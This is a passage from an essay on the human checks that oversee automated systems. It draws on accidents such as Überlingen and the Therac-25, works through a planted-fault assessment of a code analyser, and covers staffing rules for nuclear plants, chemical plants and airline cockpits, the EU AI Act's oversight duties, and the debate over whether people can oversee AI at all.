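Uber's testing record had a similar weakness. Its cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and operators said they routinely met pedestrians crossing away from marked crossings. The software couldn't anticipate these pedestrians, so the operators' attention probably accounted for some of the cars' safe driving. The record also covered periods with two employees in the car, so it was only partly evidence of how safe the cars were with one.

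In Zurich, controllers had worked alone at night for years without a collision like this one. On most nights they presumably had the screen alert and the telephones. Working alone may have seemed safe because of those other defences, which would fit Rasmussen's account of eroding defences.

A backup can also depend on the component whose failure it is supposed to guard against. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written thirty years later, Leveson observes that software often controls the hardware backups that remain. A software fault could then disable both the main system and its backup, even though a diagram would show two separate protections.

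### Warnings from people with no formal role

The controllers in Karlsruhe weren't responsible for either aircraft, and Zurich hadn't told them about the maintenance. They could have prevented the collision because they happened to have both aircraft on their screens. The technicians cut off this help when they switched off the telephones, and nobody in Zurich had considered that.

Patients provided the only real sign that something was wrong with the Therac-25. Leveson and Turner describe a woman in Yakima whose skin reddened in parallel stripes after a treatment in December 1985. The hospital kept treating her, and nobody acknowledged the malfunction until later accidents made the cause clear. A physicist at another hospital, Kennestone, had telephoned AECL about an overdose there, and Leveson and Turner argue that his first call should have led to an extensive investigation.

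Informal warnings were therefore available in both cases, but they were hard to get to someone who could act. The Karlsruhe control centre needed a working phone line to Zurich. The patients and the physicist needed a manufacturer willing to believe that its machine could be at fault. Robodebt's critics also had plenty of evidence by the end of 2016, but the government took almost three more years to change course.

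### What accident reports leave out

Investigators know how events ended, so the missing checks are much more obvious to them than they were at the time. Johnson (2004), in *Review of the BFU’s Überlingen Accident Report*, built a more detailed timeline of the collision from the perspectives of both crews and the controller. Such a timeline makes it easier to judge people by what they knew at each moment, but it is less useful for judging what an absent person would have done. The absent second controller in Zurich might have noticed the two aircraft or been just as absorbed in the delayed flight.

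The quality of the records also varies. The Robodebt commission held 303 hours of hearings and received over 958,000 documents from the government, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). But nobody officially investigated the Therac-25 accidents, and Leveson, in *Medical Devices*, acknowledges that only partial information exists about how AECL developed the software and controlled its quality. Famous cases can be atypical. Leveson and Turner point out that most computer-related accidents come from mistakes or omissions in the software's requirements, whereas the Therac-25 had errors in the code itself.

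Checks that work get much less attention than checks that fail, because usually nothing goes wrong. An incident report from SUST, Switzerland's accident investigation board, is a rare account of one that worked. An aircraft near Zurich was about to enter airspace without permission while a Czech airliner was descending towards 5,000 feet. The flight information centre told the first aircraft's pilot to go below 4,500 feet. A second later, an approach controller told the airliner to stop its descent at about 6,000 feet and warned its crew about the other aircraft. The automatic alert appeared on the controller's screen ten seconds later.

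The aircraft did not collide, and the controller's early instruction probably helped to keep them apart. The alert might have come soon enough without it, so the incident doesn't prove that the controller prevented an accident. However, the controller had begun to act before the automated alert gave any warning, and could have done the same with the alert switched off, as it was on the night of the Überlingen collision.

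Even a large collection of accident reports couldn't show how much removing a check raises the risk. Suppose 1,000 hospitals remove a check and have five accidents, while another 1,000 keep it and have one. Accidents are then five times as common without the check. If 5,000 hospitals had removed it and had the same five accidents, the rate would be one in 1,000 with or without the check. Investigators would write the same six reports in both cases, and five would describe a missing check. To tell the cases apart, someone would have to count the hospitals that removed the check and had no accident, but investigators have no reason to visit those hospitals.

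## Assessing a loss of oversight capacity

An organisation can learn what a check contributes without waiting for an accident. It can test its people and machines before it removes the check, or afterwards if it missed that chance. Gan and Gan propose a protocol for measuring how well people detect errors without their usual automated aid. A full assessment also has to cover informal checks and workload, which their protocol leaves out.

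Suppose the payment company makes 240 code changes a day. The analyser scans each change, and one of twelve reviewers then spends 15 minutes reading it. Managers propose to keep only four reviewers, who would read only the changes that the analyser flags, or every change if the analyser failed.

### Who can catch the error now

The assessment starts with a specific error, in this case code that fails on unusual customer records, such as one with an empty limit field. The company also decides that somebody has to catch the error before the change goes into use or, failing that, within ten minutes afterwards.

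The assessors then list everyone who might catch the fault. To include informal checks, they ask staff how they found the last 20 faults of this kind and look through old incident logs and messages.

| Check | What it relies on | Effect of the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer who wrote the change | The specification and the programmer's own tests | None |
| Analyser | Known patterns of error | None |
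| Reviewer | The specification and memories of past failures | Reads only flagged changes |
| Engineer on call | Alarms and failed payments | Fewer people share the rota, because reviewers take turns on it |
| Support worker | Customers' calls | Has fewer reviewers to tell about odd calls |

The managers meant to change one check, but the proposal also weakens two later ones. The programmer and the reviewer also rely on the same specification, so an error in it could mislead both.

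### Planting errors

The company now plants 200 faults of this kind in otherwise sound changes and mixes the faulty changes with 400 sound ones. Gan and Gan recommend cases that the reviewers haven't seen and for which someone else has established the right answers. Past incidents are a good source of faults, because a colleague who invents faults may share the reviewers' blind spots. The company also has to keep the planted faults out of live service. A hospital can't plant errors in real patients' treatment, so it would have to use simulations.

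One reviewer reads each change with the analyser's result, and another reads it without. The company also scores the analyser alone. Suppose it gets these results, where the last column is the square of the sensitivity *d*′:

| | Faults caught, of 200 | Sound changes stopped, of 400 | *d*′ squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyser alone | 180 | 20 | 8.6 |
| Reviewers alone | 120 | 20 | 3.6 |
| Reviewers with the analyser | 184 | 20 | 9.3 |

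If the reviewers' evidence were independent of the analyser's and they used both fully, their score with the analyser would be 8.6 + 3.6 = 12.2, and they would catch about 193 faults, but they caught 184. The shortfall could be due to overlap in the evidence, deference to the analyser, or the analyser reporting only "pass" or "fail" instead of a graded score.

The joint misses help separate these explanations. Suppose reviewers who couldn't see the analyser's result caught 10 of the 20 faults it missed, while those who saw it pass the change caught only 4. In that case, reviewers can find many of these faults, but a clean result seems to discourage them from looking. With only 20 such faults, chance could still explain the difference, so the company should plant more faults of the kind the analyser misses.

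On an ordinary day, the proposal would raise the number of undetected faults from 16 to 20 in every 200. That may be acceptable in return for saving eight salaries. But if reviewers read each change before seeing the analyser's result, and either the reviewer or the analyser could stop it, only 10 faults would go undetected, half as many as under the proposal. This arrangement would also stop more sound changes, perhaps 10 percent instead of 5.

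### A surge and an outage

If the analyser fails, all 240 daily changes go to the four remaining reviewers, who together can read 80 a day at their usual pace. A surge in flagged changes could also overload them while the analyser is working. It normally flags about 15 changes a day, but a bad update might make it flag 150.

The company should therefore repeat the test at the pace that such a day would force on people. Suppose that reviewers with five minutes per change catch only 35 percent of planted faults and still stop 5 percent of sound changes. During an outage, the company would have these choices:

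| What the four reviewers do | Faults kept from customers that day | Sound changes delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Read 80 changes properly and release the rest unread | 20% | 4 |
| Read all 240 in five minutes each | 35% | 12 |
| Do the same, but stop anything slightly suspicious | 66% | 48 |
| Read 80 properly and hold back the rest | 87% | about 160 |

The third choice follows Gan and Gan's suggestion that people could accept more false alarms during an outage. The 66 percent comes from the signal detection formula, with reviewers stopping 20 percent of sound changes. The calculation assumes that hurried reviewers can become more suspicious without becoming less accurate, which the company should also test.

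Holding changes back protects customers best, and most code can wait a few days. But some changes are urgent repairs, so the company has to decide in advance who may release them.

None of these choices helps if the analyser fails without warning. Under the proposal, nobody would read the changes it passed, so the reviewers would not notice the failure. Gan and Gan recommend periodically retesting the analyser on new cases drawn from current work. A fall in its score can show that the work has moved outside what the analyser was built to check.

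### Whether the reserve lasts until help arrives

Now suppose the company adopts a programming language that the analyser can't scan. Training new reviewers takes six months, and the company wants to catch at least half the faults in the meantime.

If untrained people score 0.25, as in Gan and Gan's illustration, the reviewers' skill is 3.6 − 0.25 = 3.35. Catching half the faults takes 2.46, so they seem to have well over what they need.

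But suppose retests show that reviewers lose 5 percent of their skill each month without practice. To have 2.46 left in the last month before the trainees are ready, they need 2.46/0.95⁵, or about 3.17, when the outage begins. They have that much today, but two months after the company adopts the proposal, they would have only 3.03. After a year, they would catch 42 percent of faults at the start of an outage.

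The reserve would therefore pass an assessment on the day of the removal but be too small two months later. To keep skill at 3.17, practice has to replace the 5 percent lost each month, or about 0.16. The company can estimate how much practice this takes by comparing people's successive scores with records of the work they did. Job titles and course attendance are poor substitutes for these records. Errors in the scores can make skill appear to fade faster than it does, and Gan and Gan correct for this by scoring two halves of each test separately.

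The company also can't wait for the tests to show a decline before starting the practice. A test of this size measures skill only to within about 1 either way, while a month's loss is 0.17. A year's loss of about 1.5 would probably stand out, but by then the reserve would have been too small for ten months.

On these figures, the company could reasonably go ahead if it held back non-urgent changes during outages, kept testing the analyser and paid for regular unaided practice. It would have to subtract the cost of these measures from the eight salaries it saved.

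### The untested parts

Gan and Gan call their steps proposed assessment questions, not a validated checklist. Some parts are well established. Psychologists have used sensitivity scores for decades, and software testers were planting faults by the 1970s. But nobody has measured how a team's unaided detection changes over years of work with a checker, or whether requiring a reserve keeps that detection high.

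The formula for lost skill also needs testing, because it assumes that people lose the same share of their skill every month, when they might forget quickly at first and slowly later. A job that takes several skills needs a separate test for each. The protocol measures whether people find an error but not how quickly, so a test of the ten-minute limit for the engineer on call would also need to record the time taken.

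The test also shares two weaknesses of the laboratory experiments: people may look harder than usual, and one change in three is faulty. The company could make the test more realistic by planting a few faults in each week's work, but collecting 200 results would then take much longer.

### Checks that have already gone

If the company removed its reviewers last year without testing them, it can't now measure how well they performed then. It can still test the people who remain, and any former reviewers who moved to other jobs. Former reviewers who do badly may have been no better before the removal, so testing them measures the company's current reserve but not how much capacity it lost.

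To estimate what it lost by removing the check, the company could restore it for a random sample of changes. Suppose reviewers again read one change in 20, without seeing the analyser's result. In 60 working days, they would read 720 changes. If 1 percent of those contained a fault that the analyser had missed, the sample would include about seven, and reviewers who caught half would find three or four. That is enough to prove that the analyser misses faults, but far too few for a good estimate. Planting errors would produce an estimate sooner, but the random sample might reveal a kind of fault that nobody would have thought to plant.

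### Smaller crews at nuclear plants

Regulators face a similar decision when a company wants to run a dangerous process with fewer people. US rules require at least two senior operators and two operators per shift at a site with one working reactor. The NRC's *Guidance for Assessing Exemption Requests* (NUREG-1791, 2005) explains that the rules reflect a "margin of safety" policy, under which a plant should have enough operators to run it safely, plus one more in case one of them becomes unable to work.

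NUREG-1791 sets out 11 steps for reviewing a plant's application for an exemption to run with a smaller crew. Reviewers begin with what the plant is asking for and what its operators would do. They then examine the conditions the plant has analysed, experience at similar plants, the division of work between people and machines, the individual tasks, the job definitions and the staffing plan. They can ask for more data before they look at the tests of the plan and decide.

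The plant has to analyse the conditions that would challenge people most, such as instrument failures, accidents, fatigue, sudden changes in workload, and important tasks that operators rarely perform. The payment company's managers would have failed here, because they had considered only days when the analyser worked.

The NRC describes its review of the tests as the most important step. The plant can base these tests on records from similar plants, real crews in simulators, or computer models of human performance. All three have limits. A new design may have few qualified operators for simulator tests, and the models often rely on estimates. The results must show that the crew can do its tasks without too much or too little work, and can keep track of what is happening.

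Finally, the reviewers ask whether the smaller crew would give at least as much assurance of safety as the existing rules. NUREG-1791 sets no general pass mark, so the plant proposes its own criteria for good performance and the reviewers decide whether they are reasonable. This leaves a lot to judgement, but the burden of proof is on the plant to justify the smaller crew.

For new reactor designs, the NRC's *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2026) adapts the same steps to rules that let companies propose their own minimum crew. Companies must also make an engineer available to help with situations that procedures and training don't cover. The engineer can be off site, and the NRC has previously accepted a response time of up to 10 minutes. The crew needs a main and a backup way to reach the engineer, different enough that one event is unlikely to disable both. The backup also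 has to work when it is needed. The Zurich air traffic centre had a backup telephone system, but it didn't work on the night of the Überlingen collision.

The guidance also describes a case in which NRC staff approved removing a check. After Three Mile Island, American plants had added a shift technical adviser, an engineer who helps the crew diagnose unusual events. The staff accepted a plan to operate a reactor designed by NuScale without a dedicated adviser. They relied partly on a test of the control room crew and an analysis of its tasks. The design also depended less on operators' actions, a second senior operator could help the supervisor, and the crew would have ample time to call for outside help.

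### Staffing at chemical plants

Around 2000, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), became concerned that chemical sites were cutting their operating teams. Smaller teams might be less able to control an emergency, and heavier workloads and fatigue could make them perform worse. HSE's *Assessing the safety of staffing arrangements for process operations* (2001) presents a method for identifying when too few people control a process. The method isn't designed to calculate the minimum number of staff, so a pass doesn't justify cutting staff until the plant only just passes.

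Conlin and O'Meara (2004) explain in *Assessing Longford Gas Plant 1 Staffing Arrangements* that the staffing assessment method concentrates on hazardous incidents, including how reliably and how soon staff would detect one. They applied it to the plant in Australia where an explosion killed two workers in 1998. A plant that runs smoothly with four operators could still fail the assessment if those four couldn't deal with a leak.

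British law gives companies a reason to use such a method, because sites with major hazards have to demonstrate that their safety arrangements, including staffing, are adequate (Conlin and Brabazon, 2001, *Assessing the Safety of Process Operation Staffing Arrangements*). HSE's *Human factors* page calls the method essential guidance for assessing staffing before and after a change. The second assessment matters because people may leave or take on other work in ways the plan didn't foresee.

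Even so, the Energy Institute's *Safe staffing arrangements*, a user guide that extends the method to automated plants, reports that HSE had seen some companies cut or reorganise their teams without considering how this might affect safety.

### One pilot during cruise

Airlines have a similar interest in smaller crews. Under a proposal called *extended minimum-crew operations*, two pilots would handle take-off and landing, but one would fly alone during cruise while the other rested. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, commissioned a study of this idea and of flights with only one pilot on board.

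The researchers used flight simulators as well as risk analysis. *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) reports on experiments that examined pilots' workload, situational awareness and decisions, both in normal flight and during failures, the conditions that matter most for a reserve.

EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, safety equivalent to that of two-pilot crews "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". According to AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025), the study found existing technology could not adequately deal with a pilot who became incapacitated, tired or drowsy, or with the loss of cross-checking between pilots.

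The resting pilot is still on board but cannot take over quickly. Somebody or something first has to notice that the pilot at the controls is asleep or ill. The resting pilot then has to wake up, reach the controls and work out what has happened. A resting pilot also cannot notice that a colleague has entered the wrong altitude.

AFM's headline overstates the finding. The researchers couldn't establish that flying with one pilot during cruise would be as safe as flying with two, but they did not show that it would cause more accidents. AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025) reports that EASA would need more research and new technology before it could recommend the change. Airliners are already so safe that a small increase in risk would be hard to detect in a simulator, so it is sensible to require the people who want to remove the second pilot to supply the evidence.

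### Minimum practice

Some regulators also set a minimum amount of practice. Gan and Gan cite the American rule that a reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per calendar quarter to keep an active licence. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of supervised work before returning to normal duty. Operators also take an operating test every year and practise handling certain abnormal events, in a simulator if necessary.

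Airline pilots in the United States may fly a type of aircraft only if they have made three take-offs and landings in that type in the previous 90 days. This rule gives pilots recent practice at the busiest parts of a flight, but they can meet it while the autopilot flies almost everything in between. In 2013 the FAA encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency was poorly placed to determine how often pilots did so.

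Shifts and landings are easy to count but only a rough guide to skill. An operator could work seven quiet shifts without diagnosing a fault, which is why the annual test and the simulated emergencies matter. Gan and Gan suggest that other organisations copy this combination of a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular unaided test, and supervised work for anyone who falls below the minimum. They would base the minimum on the share of errors that people need to catch. For the payment company's reviewers, it would be the amount of practice that adds 0.16 a month, which might be ten changes or a hundred.

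### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The Act classes many systems used for hiring and for judging people's creditworthiness as high-risk. According to Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, the version of the Act that the European Parliament approved requires overseers to be able to understand a system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output, override or stop it, and remain aware of automation bias. These requirements apply only as far as they are appropriate and proportionate.

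Article 26 requires *deployers*, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them in the work. Gan and Gan point out that the Act doesn't specify how those people stay competent once AI does the routine work, or how to verify that they could manage without it. Awareness of automation bias also doesn't guarantee that people will avoid it. In the experiments by Skitka's group, teaching students about the two kinds of automation error reduced only one of them.

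Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage against a list of wanted people. A deployer may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, migration, border control and asylum work, so some of the most consequential uses may be exempt.

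Working separately is important, because double-checks showed no clear benefit when the nurses told a colleague the expected answer first. But two officers who work separately can still make the same mistake if both see the same blurred picture beside the same 98 percent match score. To make their checks more independent, a deployer could hide the score and give one officer other evidence, such as where the person was that day.

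These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

### Do oversight rules ask too much of people?

Ben Green, an American researcher who reviewed 41 policy documents on human oversight, argued in 2022 that oversight rules assume abilities people lack. As Sterz and colleagues summarise the criticism, people often miss a system's errors and override it when it is right. There is little evidence that people and machines reliably make better decisions together than either would alone. Oversight may then mainly make a flawed system look acceptable. Green wanted institutions to produce evidence that people can oversee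 a system before anyone relies on them to do so.

Organisations often introduce such systems because they expect them to outperform human experts, and then appoint the same experts to catch the systems' mistakes. A check that is less accurate than the system can still be worth having, but someone has to measure whether it is.

Sterz and colleagues respond that oversight can work when the overseer has the power to change what happens, knows enough about the situation, can act on their own decisions, and wants to reduce the risk. A reviewer who can't block a change lacks power, and one who has only the analyser's verdict lacks knowledge. Someone who watches an uneventful screen for hours may be unable to keep paying attention, however much they want to. A manager whose bonus depends on fast releases may not want to find faults.

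These conditions are useful for finding out why a particular check is weak. They don't refute Green, because a list of what overseers need isn't evidence that they have it. Sterz and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions are vague and don't specify how much of each is enough.

They also cite cases in which people did catch automated errors, and research on better ways to divide the work. In one approach, the machine proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the machine acts alone. Otherwise a person must pick from the set, and on some tasks this restriction makes decisions more accurate on average. But because the person can't choose an answer outside the set, if it contains the right answer 95 percent of the time, nobody can correct the machine's errors in the other 5 percent.

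Gaube and colleagues answer the criticism partly by asking less of any one person. They distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which developers look for problems across many cases, and from compliance oversight, which enforces laws and contracts. Systemic oversight is close to Green's own preference for oversight by institutions. It suits a problem like the heart-sound AI's decline, which a hospital could spot more easily than a single doctor. It works less well for a single disastrous error, because good results in other cases don't offset the harm.

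They also distinguish three levels of ambition for oversight. At the lowest, the overseer only has to take over when the system fails. At the second, the overseer has to detect the system's errors. At the highest, the overseer and the system are expected to do better together than either would alone. An organisation that claims the highest level should have to provide more evidence than one that claims the lowest, though even taking over requires a person who understands what is happening.

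Gaube and colleagues provide a template for organisations to record who oversees what. Like the four conditions, it can expose gaps, such as an overseer with no time for the job. A completed template doesn't show that anyone catches errors, just as two signatures on a drug chart didn't show that two nurses had checked independently. Seeded errors could provide some of the evidence Green wants before a system goes into use.
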